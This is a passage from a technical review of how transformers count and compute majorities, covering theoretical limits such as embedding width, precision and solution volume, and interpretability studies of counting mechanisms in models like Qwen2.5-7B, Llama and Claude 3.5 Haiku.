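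Zhang and colleagues report no histogram, ranking or majority task. Their closest tasks are a sum over the sequence and parity, both with 100% accuracy, and balanced brackets, with 98%. All sequences had ten tokens, so these scores don't measure accuracy on longer ones. For tasks like the sum, the model is also given its earlier outputs, so it can probably add each new input to the previous total, but a histogram model has no running total to use.

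The copying rule makes it hard to count in one step because each head fetches only one number. Collecting information from the whole input may therefore take more layers as the input grows. Zhang and colleagues let a head average instead of copy, and extracted a program for the average of all inputs so far. If the inputs are 0s and 1s, that average is the share of 1s, and a binary majority program would only have to compare it with one half, though they didn't test that step.

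### Do these programs tell us about ordinary transformers?

One objection to this work is that it explains networks nobody otherwise uses. Their numerical attention adds values instead of averaging them, and their categorical attention picks one position instead of spreading its weight over several. The histogram program therefore can't show how an ordinary transformer counts despite averaging, because the network was designed to avoid that problem.

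Friedman and colleagues reply in part that an ordinary transformer can imitate numerical attention with one attention head, a BOS token and a feed-forward layer, as in the networks that the Tracr compiler builds. This shows that an ordinary transformer could count in the same way, but training might still produce a different method. The two kinds of network also behave differently. When Friedman and colleagues doubled the vocabulary size and maximum length to 16, Transformer Programs scored more than 50 percentage points below standard transformers in the hardest case.

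The objection is stronger against claims about mechanism than against the audit's findings about testing. Any network that chooses among labels from its training data can lack the label for a rare count, whether its attention adds or averages. A sample of 2,000 inputs is also just as likely to miss 42 failures in an ordinary transformer, and there nobody could trace the cause by reading the code.

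Researchers currently have to choose between exact programs for unusual networks and approximate programs for ordinary ones. Transformer Programs are exact, and on a small enough domain researchers can establish that they are correct. The programs that Huang and colleagues extract from ordinary transformers are approximate, and mostly describe models that already generalise to longer inputs. The exact programs aren't necessarily easier to understand. The most-frequent program from an ordinary four-layer model has three lines, while the four-layer ranking programs in the audit have more than 2,000. Ranking is a harder task, so the comparison isn't fair, but none of the studies of constrained transformers tried the easier task.

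## What limits the counts and majorities a transformer can learn?

The three-line program for finding the most frequent letter works on inputs of any length if every letter has its own direction in the residual stream and the arithmetic is exact. In a real network, vectors have limited width, numbers have limited precision, and training has to find suitable weights from examples. Researchers have published theorems about each limit, but some prove less than they appear to.

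### Vocabulary size and vector width

Yehudai and colleagues study how the difficulty of counting depends on the embedding width d, the vocabulary size m and the sequence length n. In their *query count* task, the model outputs the number of times the last token occurs in the sequence, which is the histogram task at a single position. In *most frequent element*, it outputs the count of the most common token, not the token itself. For the sequence a a b b a c c d a, both answers are 4.

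If d is at least m, the symbol vectors can all be perpendicular to one another, and the model can use inventory-based counting. In this method, uniform attention collects a histogram of the whole sequence, and a feed-forward layer of width d reads off the last token's count.

If the number of dimensions d is smaller than the number of symbols m, some symbols' vectors overlap. When there are at least twice as many symbols as dimensions, the largest overlap is at least 1/√(2d − 1) (the Welch bound), or about 0.089 for d = 64. Suppose a sequence contains 32 copies of each of the two symbols that overlap most. The entry for one of them is then off by at least 32 × 0.089, or almost 3. So the simple histogram method fails on some inputs, but other methods may still work.

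Yehudai and colleagues call their alternative CountAttend. In this construction, described earlier, attention picks out the tokens that match the last one, and a feed-forward layer inverts the resulting weight of 1/c. The width d only has to exceed the logarithm of m, because attention suppresses the overlapping tokens. Suppressing them requires multiplying the attention scores by about log(2n)/(1 − J), where J is the largest overlap. This factor is about 11 for 1,000 tokens and an overlap of 0.3.

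Their feed-forward layer uses four neurons per possible count, or 4,000 for 1,000 tokens. Their lower bound for any such layer, mentioned earlier, is also proportional to n, but it is too high. The proof assumes that one straight segment can never cover more than a few neighbouring counts, which is true only for the smallest counts. For example, a single segment can approximate the curve for every count from 82 to 100 with an error below one half, so rounding gives the right answer. In general, a segment can cover the counts from a to b if √a and √b differ by less than 1. The number of neurons therefore has to grow only with √n, to roughly 32 for 1,000 tokens.

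A more serious problem is that the attention weights for high counts are very close together. Near a count of 1,000, the weights for consecutive counts differ by only about one millionth. The problem remains even if the network avoids the inversion by choosing among labels.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Yehudai and colleagues also prove a limit for query count in transformers of any depth. They compare a sequence of N copies of one token, followed by the same token again, with a sequence in which the N copies are of a different token with a very similar embedding. The correct counts differ by N, so the network has to turn a small difference between embeddings into a large difference between answers. On at least one such sequence, the error is at least:

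N/2 − K · R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

Here R is the greatest length of an embedding, and K limits how much the network can magnify differences. If the weights are fixed, the error must eventually grow with the sequence length.

The formula is much less informative about vocabulary. Two embeddings of length R can be at most 2R apart, and the formula improves on this limit only when m exceeds 2^d, which is 65,536 symbols even for d = 16. According to the paper's abstract, a vocabulary larger than d forces the weights "to scale polynomially", but the exponent in the corresponding theorem is 1/d. For d = 64, going from 64 to 512 symbols raises m^(1/d) by about 3%.

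A stronger result is that a single-layer transformer with h heads and p bits per number can find the most frequent element only if d · h · p is at least a constant times the smaller of m and n.

To see why, imagine that Alice and Bob each have a set of items and want to know whether the sets overlap. Alice writes the first half of a sequence and Bob writes the second, with one token per item. The highest count is 2 if they share an item and 1 if they don't, so a transformer that finds the highest count can answer their question. To run the transformer together, Alice mainly has to send Bob her half of each head's weighted sum, which takes about d · h · p bits. By a classic theorem, Alice and Bob need to exchange at least as many bits as there are possible items, so d · h · p must be at least about that large.

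This limit holds for any weights and any size of feed-forward layer. It also applies to models that output the most frequent token instead of its count, because Alice and Bob could check whether they both have that token. It doesn't extend to deeper transformers, whose later layers can use all n vectors. The models that Huang and colleagues decompiled for finding the most frequent token were well within the limit, with 26 letters and 256 entries per vector.

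A width of d = m is enough for the most frequent element task, but finding the highest count takes about m² neurons in a single hidden layer, or fewer with more layers. The three-line program doesn't need this many neurons because it outputs the token, not the count.

### What happened in training

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers on query count, with widths of 16, 32 and 64, vocabularies of 16 to 512 symbols, and sequences of 50, 100 and 200 tokens. They divided each model's average error by the expected count. This relative error rose with vocabulary size until the models did no better than a constant guess. Wider embeddings pushed this rise to larger vocabularies, as did extra layers and heads, but none of these changes prevented it.

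The measured decline in performance is gradual, although the abstract reports "a strict performance drop at the theoretical threshold" of d = m. The decline may also have other causes, because a larger vocabulary lowers the average count of each symbol as well as putting more embeddings in the same space. In sequences of 100 random tokens, each symbol occurs about six times on average if there are 16 symbols, but only 0.2 times if there are 512. The experiments show that large vocabularies were harder to learn in 3,000 training steps, but they don't establish d = m as a general threshold. Some of the histogram networks that Behrens and colleagues trained counted accurately with overlapping embeddings.

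Models trained on 50-token sequences failed on even slightly longer ones. The paper's appendix describes learned position codes, which would have had no training beyond position 50, so this failure may have little to do with counting. The models had a similar problem with symbols they hadn't seen in training, but they could count these when the researchers replaced the learned embeddings with fixed random vectors.

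The team also asked four language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters for an immediate count. The lists had 5 to 30 items and used two, four or eight different symbols. Errors rose with length in all four models, but much faster in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B than in Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini. Crowded embeddings probably don't explain the errors, because the models' vectors have thousands of entries and each list contained at most eight different symbols.

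### A lead of one token

Binary majority has only two symbols, so the limit is the string's length rather than the model's width. If the 1s outnumber the 0s by one in a string of n tokens, the two symbols' shares differ by 1/n. Changing a single 1 to a 0 then reverses the majority but moves the averaged vector by only 1/n of the distance between the two symbols' value vectors.

If the read-out multiplies both shares by k, the logits differ by k/n. This table shows what happens when k stays at 330:

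| Tokens | Share of 1s | Difference between logits | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.5098 | 6.47 | 99.8% |
| 151 | 0.5033 | 2.19 | 89.9% |
| 1,001 | 0.5005 | 0.33 | 58.2% |
| 10,001 | 0.50005 | 0.03 | 50.8% |

The correct answer has the highest logit in every row, but its probability falls from one row to the next. To keep that probability at 90%, k has to be about 2.2 times n.

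Precision also has to grow, by about one bit each time the length doubles. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, the nearest values to 0.5 are about 0.498 and 0.504. If a string has 257 1s and 256 0s, the shares of 1s and 0s both round to exactly 0.5, so they no longer show which is the majority. A model can avoid this error by storing the difference between the shares instead, because floating-point numbers are more finely spaced near zero. But rounding can still erase the difference when the model adds it to a larger number.

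A similar limit applies to deeper networks. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that flipping one input bit changes the output by at most a constant divided by the string length n. Their proof assumes that layer normalisation adds a small positive number ε to the variance, as it usually does. A transformer with fixed weights then can't keep a fixed margin between the two majority answers as strings grow. The same is true of any task where flipping a single bit can change the answer, including reporting the first bit.

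But the constant can be very large. With a common ε of 0.00001, each normalisation step can magnify differences by up to about 316 times. The theorem is therefore consistent with trained majority models scoring perfectly on strings of up to 150 tokens.

### How many settings of the weights solve majority?

Even if a network can compute the majority, the weights that do so may be hard to find. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculate the normalised exact-solution volume, which is the probability that a network with every weight drawn at random from a fixed range is right on every string of length n.

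Their majority model has one layer with one attention head, no position codes, no residual connection and no layer normalisation. It multiplies the attention scores by log n, which helps attention stay focused in long inputs. For odd n, the volume shrinks in proportion to 1/(n log n).

The factor 1/n comes from majorities that lead by only one token. All strings with the same number of 1s give the same attention output, which lies on the line segment between the value vectors for 0 and 1. The output layer must place its decision boundary between the outputs for the two middle counts, which are at most 1/n of the segment's length apart. The layer's bias must therefore fall in an interval whose width shrinks as 1/n.

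The factor 1/log n comes from attention. If X is the difference between the scores of a 1 and a 0 before the multiplication by log n, each 1 gets n^X times the weight of each 0. For 101 tokens and X = 1, each 1 gets 101 times the weight, so most of the attention goes to the 1s in any mixed string, and the gap between the two middle counts shrinks from 0.0099 to about 0.0004. The gap stays close to 1/n only if X is within about 1/log n of zero, and the chance of drawing such a value also falls as 1/log n.

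Weights that work at every length therefore have zero volume in this model, because they must belong to every one of these shrinking sets. Such weights exist, such as those that give exactly equal attention and put the boundary exactly halfway, but a random draw will almost never produce them. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that majority has positive volume in a different model, with layer normalisation and ε = 0. Zhu and Chiang's result doesn't refute this, because normalisation without ε can magnify arbitrarily small differences.

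Zhu and Chiang compared the volumes with the accuracy of trained models. They trained 20 models per task on strings of up to 51 bits and tested them on strings of up to 511.

| Task | Volume in proportion to | Accuracy at 511 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Report the first bit | A constant | 100% |
| Majority | 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| Report the bit at a given position | 1/n³ | 59.6% |

The models for the first and last tasks used position codes. For parity, the volume is zero when the number of bits in the string exceeds the number of hidden neurons by more than one.

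The ranking by volume matches the ranking by accuracy, but it covers only three tasks, and another result contradicts it. When Zhu and Chiang gave the majority model wave-shaped position codes, its volume shrank faster, as 1/(n³ log n), yet its accuracy at 511 bits was 87.5%. Volume measures the chance that randomly drawn weights succeed, but training can favour some regions of weight space over others.

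Accuracy is also a less demanding measure than volume, which counts only perfect solutions. If the test strings were random bits, an error rate of 17.4% would correspond to a boundary misplaced by about five 1s in a 511-bit string, or 1% of its length. At 51 bits, the same 1% would cause almost no errors, because the possible shares of 1s are about 2% apart. Training on short strings therefore does little to make the boundary more precise. In this model, any slight bias towards one symbol also grows with length because of the multiplication by log n.

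### When the relevant bits are hidden

Majority seems much harder to learn when the model has to discover which bits count. In this *k-majority* problem, the answer is the majority of k bits at fixed but unknown positions in a string of n bits. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) present a proof in *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* that gradient descent fails to learn this when k is proportional to n.

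They write the two answers as +1 and −1, so a model that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1. Their theorem states that the error stays close to 1 after any number of training steps polynomial in n, even with exponentially many examples. They argue that the gradient would be almost the same whichever positions were relevant, so a slight inaccuracy in it could hide the remaining differences and leave training with no information about which bits to use.

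The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the hidden majority is taken over 50 of 100 bits. The majority of all 100 bits agrees with it about 75% of the time, so a model can do better than chance without having learned any of the relevant positions. If it outputs +0.5 or −0.5 according to the overall majority, its squared error is 0.25 when it is right and 2.25 when it is wrong, for an average of about 0.75. That is well below 1 and requires no training.

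The mistake is the claim that, for a typical string, almost exactly half of all sets of k positions have a majority of ones. In a string with 55 ones and 45 zeros, almost nine out of ten sets of 50 positions contain at least as many ones as zeros.

Simple averages over the data can also identify the relevant bits. If the answer is the majority of 51 bits out of 101, each of those 51 agrees with the answer about 55.6% of the time, while each of the others agrees 50% of the time. With 10,000 examples, chance variation in these figures is only about half a percentage point, which is small enough to tell the two groups apart. This doesn't prove that a transformer trained by gradient descent will find the relevant bits, but Kövér and colleagues report that models trained on majorities of a few selected bits showed patterns similar to those trained on whole-input majority.

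The argument for failure works better for parity, the task it comes from, because no single bit correlates with the parity of the hidden bits. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that this problem remains hard for statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a transformer can learn hidden-bit parity if training also supplies the correct intermediate results, a method called teacher forcing.

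*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about the logical functions AND and OR, but an appendix applies this method to k-majority. The relevant bits are divided into pairs, and the model is given the average of each pair as a hint. The average is +1 or −1 if the two bits match and 0 if they differ. The sum of these averages is half the sum of all the relevant bits, so it has the same sign.

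The model is a single attention layer with no feed-forward layer. It has a separate set of attention weights for each pair and starts by attending equally to all the bits. Each hint correlates only with its own two bits, so the gradient is much larger for those two. After one large training step, each set of weights puts about half of its attention on each bit in its pair, so together the sets identify all the relevant positions. Computing the majority also requires taking the sign of the sum, which the theorem's final formula omits.

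These hints provide a lot of help, since whoever prepares them has to know which bits are relevant. Hu and colleagues call their version a "local majority" problem and say it isn't equivalent to the general one. Their result shows that such hints are sufficient, but the faulty theorem doesn't establish that they are necessary.

Even a correct proof that k-majority is hard to learn wouldn't contradict the success of models trained on whole-input majority. When every bit counts, the model doesn't have to find hidden positions, and the right attention pattern is uniform. A transformer with small initial weights already attends almost equally to every token, so it starts close to that pattern and mainly has to learn the read-out.

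## How do large language models keep a count?

A language model could count the apples in a list in parallel, as the small models above do, using attention to collect information from all the apples at once. Or it could keep a running count, adding one at each apple to the count stored at the previous apple.

Running counters suit recurrent networks, an older design that processes tokens one after another. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out that such a network can update a stored count at every token. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, so each position can use only what earlier positions computed in the layers below. If every item adds one to the previous item's count, each further item needs another layer, and a long list uses up all the layers. A parallel tally needs only one layer, but the attention weights for high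 counts are nearly equal.

### A count stored at each item

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues looked for a counter in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 28 layers, in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025). Each prompt had a list of one to nine fruits, such as "apple, apple, apple", and a question about how many there were. When all the fruits were the same, the model answered correctly about 92% of the time.

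CountScope is a tool for finding what number a token's activations carry. It copies the activations into a short counting prompt with a placeholder item and records the number the model gives. For example, if the activations of the third apple make the model answer "three", they carry a count of three.

In the first test, the question came after the list. Setting the activations of the whole list to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.65 on average, while zeroing the question lowered it by 0.03. (The main text gives 0.73 for the list, but the appendix's results for individual counts average 0.65.) Zeroing only the last item lowered it by 0.95. This exceeds the average for the whole list partly because zeroing the whole list had almost no effect when it had one or two items. The model had therefore formed a count by the end of the list, before it reached the question.

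CountScope then gave the following probabilities for the right count, in prompts that began with the question:

| Count | Item, all fruits the same | Item, all fruits different | Comma, all fruits different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

When the fruits differed, the items soon stopped encoding a clear count, but the commas still did. From the second comma on, each comma encoded one more than the number of items before it, so the third comma encoded a four. The model also relied on the commas. When Hasani and colleagues overwrote every comma's activations with those of the first comma, performance fell by 0.75 for identical fruits and 0.97 for mixed ones. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B got at least 97% of identical-fruit lists right when they had no separators, so it doesn't need commas to count them. Llama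 3 got at most 25% right without separators.

A model that has a count at each item could be adding one to a stored count as it goes, or it could be tallying the items so far at every item in parallel. To distinguish the two, Hasani and colleagues copied the last few items of one list over the first few items of another. Suppose the last two items of a seven-item list replace the first two of a five-item list. If each later item tallies everything before it and itself, the count at the third item should be three and the model should answer "five". If each later item adds one to a stored count, the count at the third item should be eight and the model should answer "ten".

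Qwen2.5-7B gave the running counter's prediction an average probability of 0.82, and Llama 3 gave it 0.70, when two items were copied and the question came first. With one copied item, the probabilities were 0.00 and 0.03. With two copied items but the question after the list, they were 0.10 and 0.00. The evidence for a running counter is therefore strong only when the question comes before the list. Hasani and colleagues also describe the counter as memoryless, meaning it uses only the latest count. The experiment can't establish this, because the copied items came first and there were no earlier counts to ignore.

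Another experiment suggests that the final answer doesn't depend only on the latest count. When the last item of a short list replaced the last item of a longer one, the answer tended to be one less than the longer list's length. When the replacement came from a longer list, the answer tended to match that list's length. Both results fit a model that returns the largest count stored anywhere in the list, but the support is uneven. Hasani and colleagues score such predictions by averaging the rise in the predicted answer's probability and the fall in the original answer's, so a perfect score is about 1. With two copied items, the score was 0.80 when they came from the longer list and 0.49 when they came from the shorter one.

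In lists with several kinds of fruit, each group had its own counter. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four peaches, the last item of each group carried that group's count. If the four peaches were replaced with apples, the last apple carried a four, not a six. The counter continued only if the interruption was very short, such as a single orange. This may explain why Llama 3 got at most about 6% of totals right for lists in which some kinds repeated, although it counted a single kind in the same lists with at least 90% accuracy.

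Keeping separate counts resembles the histogram task. If fruits of the same kind were always next to each other, returning the largest count would give the frequency of the most common fruit. But none of these experiments asked a language model to name the most frequent item. The causal evidence on majority described above comes from small models, and it is unknown whether large models also solve the task by averaging.

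### Does depth limit the counter?

To find where the count forms, Hasani and colleagues copied an item's activations from only the lower layers into CountScope and had the model recompute the rest. Small counts appeared from about layer 5, and counts up to nine by about layer 16. A counter that needs roughly one more layer for each item would produce this pattern, and they conclude that a model's depth limits how high it can count.

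The limit applies to this way of counting, not to transformers in general, since the one-layer constructions described earlier can count well past nine. Depth can't explain all the differences between models. In a later study by the same group, Qwen2.5-7B correctly counted 38% of lists of 11 to 20 identical items, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has the same architecture but more mathematical training, correctly counted 95%.

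A count behaves somewhat like a position along a line. Hasani and colleagues averaged the activations at each place in the list and subtracted the average for the third place from the average for the sixth. Adding this difference to the third apple's activations in layers 21 to 26 made the model treat it more like the sixth. For shifts of one to four places, the scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.85. The supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* reports that differences measured on lists of fruit also worked on lists of animals, with accuracies of 54% to 81%. The count is therefore at least partly separate from the items being counted.

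### Characters in a line

Language models also use parallel tallies. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, as in old emails. The model has to estimate how many characters are already on the line, compare that number with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. It also has to learn the length of each token during training, because the input doesn't include it.

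The researchers took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks and rewrapped the text at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places.

Five heads in the first layer do most of the counting. Each head uses the previous line break as a reference, much as the small models use BOS. For the first few tokens of a line, the head attends only to the line break. Its attention then spreads over a limited number of recent tokens, and the head eventually stops attending to the line break. These heads can't be continuing a count from the previous token, because no earlier layer has computed one.

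Suppose a head attends only to the line break for four tokens and can then spread its attention over eight tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so full attention to the line break means roughly 16 characters since the break, and no attention to it means at least 48. The head's output reflects this estimate, corrected if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. Different heads shift their attention away from the line break at different points, and the sum of their outputs covers the whole line. Heads in the second layer then refine the estimate.

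This tally covers a much longer range than the fruit counter but is less exact. Classifiers trained on the activations after these early layers were typically off by about five characters. That matters only near the end of a line, whereas any error in the fruit count makes the answer wrong.

### Why the character count lies on a curve

The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. Giving each count its own dimension would use up too much of the residual stream. Placing the counts along a straight line would require either very long vectors for high counts or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. A curve that bends through several dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths and the gaps large enough to tell neighbouring counts apart.

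The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. The model stores the width of each earlier line at the line break that ends it, on a similar curve. Some attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, rotate one curve against the other so that a count lines up with a width slightly larger than itself. The match is therefore strongest when the current line is almost full, and the head then attends to the earlier line break. If the count and the width were each stored as a single number, their product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the line width.

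A single boundary head can give nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, but several heads with different offsets together give a distinct output for each distance. Near its end, the network represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Such a boundary, fitted to average activations, predicted line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

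Interventions support this account. In one prompt, the line had reached 42 of an allowed 50 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten with its space and full stop. The model correctly predicted a line break. The researchers then replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, and the model's prediction changed as if the line had that length. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough. Setting those dimensions to zero across many texts hurt predictions mainly where the next token was a line break, so the model uses them for little else.

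The mechanism also predicts a way to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a passage in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew these heads away from the line break and disrupted the prediction, even though the line's length hadn't changed. Of 180 two-character strings, most had only a moderate effect. The few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and strings that distracted the heads more tended to disrupt it more.

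T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats part of the analysis on openly available models. It finds similar features that respond to a limited range of positions and reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it breaks lines.

### Counting down to a target

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a related mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to write, for example, a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always hit the exact length for targets below 11 words, and its median error was under four words for a target of 24.

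To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers paired prompts that differed only in the number of words requested. Suppose one prompt asks for 6 words and the other for 10, and the model begins both sentences with the same five words. The researchers stopped the longer sentence after those five words and copied activations from the 6-word prompt into it, one layer at a time. If the model then favoured "telescope", the last word of the shorter sentence, as the next word, the copied activations had shortened the sentence it was planning.

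Patching the token "-word", which follows the number, had this effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 and almost no effect after that. The length information therefore moves from the number to "-word" early on, and later tokens use it there until layer 18, though "-word" may still carry it in later layers.

Three attention heads in layer 18 respond strongly to "-word" while the model writes. One responds most in the early part of the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end, so together they track how much is left. The evidence for the individual heads is less direct than the evidence for the layer, because it comes from the sizes of their outputs rather than from ablations.

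The target can also be implicit. In another experiment, Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length and let it predict where a third would end. The closing marks of the first two strings held the target. The original strings had 30, 40 or 50 characters. When the researchers patched in closing marks from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the predicted length of the third string tracked the shorter length nearly as well as in an ordinary prompt with the shorter strings.

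In Llama, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the current position and the target length lie on matching curves and line up when they are equal. Two models from different companies appear to have learned the same way to compare a count with a limit. The study doesn't show how Llama computes the current position, whether by a parallel tally or a running counter.

Dunefsky and colleagues also searched 10,000 text samples and 5,000 chat conversations for places where the output of layer 18's attention resembled the end of a countdown. They found examples near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, table cells, haiku lines and sequences of coin tosses. They picked these examples by hand and didn't intervene on them, so the search suggests where the mechanism operates but doesn't prove that the model depends on it there.

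### Splitting a long list

If an internal counter works only for short lists, dividing a long list should help. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, a follow-up to the fruit study. They used vertical bars to divide lists of identical items into groups of 6 to 9 for the smaller models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared four prompts, two with bars and two without. In each pair, one prompt asked only for the total, and the other asked the model to count step by step or, if there were bars, to write down the count for each part first.

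| Model | Items | Whole list, total only | Whole list, step by step | Parts, total only | Parts, each written down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31–40 | 6% | 3% | 5% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31–40 | 2% | 0% | 3% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31–40 | 40% | 30% | 0% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31–40 | 4% | 2% | 89% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

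Most models needed both the bars and the written counts. Bars alone often made things worse, possibly because the counter restarts at each bar and the model then reports the size of the largest part instead of the total. For lists of up to 30 items, the wrong answer matched the size of the largest part in 13% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors and 43.6% of Llama 3's. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with bars even when they weren't told to write out steps. The math model may add up the parts internally, and Gemini may reason before answering anyway.

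The prompt for the "step by step" column didn't specify any steps, and writing a sentence about counting and then guessing doesn't help a model. The poor results in that column therefore don't show that written reasoning is useless without bars.

Hasani and colleagues then traced the count through Qwen2.5-7B in three stages:

1. **Counting a part.** CountScope found each part's count at its last item and last comma, and found that the count restarted after each bar. Zeroing the last item and comma sharply reduced the probability that the model would write the right number for that part.
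2. **Writing the part's count.** When the model wrote a part's number, attention in layers 19 to 23 went mainly to that part's last item and comma. Blocking heads one at a time showed that head 13 in layer 22 mattered most.
3. **Adding up.** For the total, attention went to the written numbers and largely ignored the original list. Head 1 in layer 22 mattered most.

To test the last stage, they took two responses, one with part counts of 7, 4 and 8 (total 19) and the other with 5, 6 and 3 (total 14), and swapped the activations around the second number in layers 18 to 24. They left the written text unchanged. The answers changed to 21 and 12, the totals with the 4 and the 6 exchanged. The total therefore depends on activations at the written numbers. These activations may simply encode the written digits, so the swap doesn't show that the model keeps a separate hidden total.

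Most of the remaining mistakes came from counting the parts. Llama 3's accuracy on the part counts was only 48%, but it correctly added the numbers it had written 96% of the time.

Vision-language models seem to count objects in images in a similar way. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Hasani and colleagues usually found the total around the last object in reading order, although in larger images the background carried more of the count than the objects did. Drawing lines that divided each image into four regions raised accuracy on 10 to 20 objects from 10.0% to 50.4%, while asking for written reasoning raised it only to 15.3%. *Counting Circuits* (2026) uses patching to trace how the count reaches the answer. Patching the image tokens had the largest effect on the answer up to about layer 15. After that, patching the last token of the prompt had the largest effect, which peaked at layer 23, and the correct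 number ranked first among the possible outputs by layers 27 and 28. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, which tests models on pictures of Go boards, finds that the visual part of the model still separates quantities beyond the range it was trained on, which suggests that later stages cause many of the errors.

### Counting with written reasoning

Items in a list of fruit are next to one another, but in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered 1 to 20 short records about cities through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models how many there were. They compared 12 pairs, mostly the same model in two modes, with one answering immediately and the other after written reasoning. In the shortest passages, median accuracy without reasoning fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and zero for twenty.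 Averaged over all counts and lengths, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points.

The internal analysis used Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with passages of about 10,000 tokens. Without reasoning, both models gathered information from many records at once. The most relevant heads spread their attention almost as widely as if they attended equally to 80% of the records. Disabling these heads at the point of answering changed the answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads in the same layers.

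This result looks more like a parallel tally than the fruit-list results did, but the records also carried rough running counts. A linear read-out estimated a record's place in the sequence well (R² of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma), but a classifier predicted the exact place correctly only 46% and 40% of the time. The answer position may therefore combine many noisy counts instead of tallying the records afresh. Shan and colleagues also tried to raise or lower the answer by shifting the last record's activations along the direction that encoded its place. This failed in both models, although a similar shift had worked on short lists of fruit.

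With reasoning, the models wrote out the records one by one. Before each new entry, certain heads attended mainly to the next record in the passage. Shan and colleagues disabled these heads partway through and measured how much more often the models failed:

| Failure | Model | Increase, selected heads | Increase, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next record wrong | Qwen3-8B | 60 points | 10 points |
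| Next record wrong | Gemma-4-E4B | 80 points | 6.7 points |
| Final count wrong | Qwen3-8B | 100 points | 36.7 points |
| Final count wrong | Gemma-4-E4B | 100 points | 56.7 points |

Intervening on the random heads also damaged the final count considerably, so the results for the next record are better evidence of what the selected heads do.

A model can get around the depth limit by writing the records down. Each new token passes through all the layers again and can use what the model has already written, so a counter can advance one entry at a time without extra layers. But errors add up as the list grows. If the model has a 2% chance of missing each record, independently of the others, it gets a list of five right about 90% of the time and a list of twenty only about 67% of the time. This may be why reasoning models still lost accuracy when passages were long and contained many records.

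Shan and colleagues tested for a counter by copying the activations of one entry over those of the entry before it. They used lists without written numbers, so the model couldn't read its progress from the text. If the activations of the sixth entry replace those of the fifth, a model that tracks its progress should skip the sixth record and go on to the seventh. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. In control trials, Qwen never did so and Gemma did so twice. In nearly all the successful trials, the model also continued correctly to the record after that.

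But the copied activations also identify a particular city, so a model could skip ahead without counting by finding the record that follows that city in the passage. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the activations carry both kinds of information. Their measurements of how clearly the model represents its progress have a similar weakness. A classifier identified an entry's place in Qwen's written list 98% of the time, but the lists were numbered, so the classifier could have relied on information from the written numbers.

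There is clearer evidence that the models get their final answer by counting the list they have written, not the original records. Zeroing the activations of the original records after the model had finished its list left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Zeroing the written list's activations reduced accuracy to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma.

Shan and colleagues also trained two small transformers, each with four layers and eight heads, to count up to ten occurrences of chosen letters in 256 characters of shuffled Shakespeare. One wrote out each matching letter, without numbers, before answering, and reached 95% accuracy. The other answered directly and stayed at 21%. The direct model developed heads that attended to many matches at once, while the model that wrote out the matches developed heads that picked out the next match. Ordinary training on written steps is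 therefore enough to produce these next-match heads.

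## Why do language models miscount when the count is encoded inside them?

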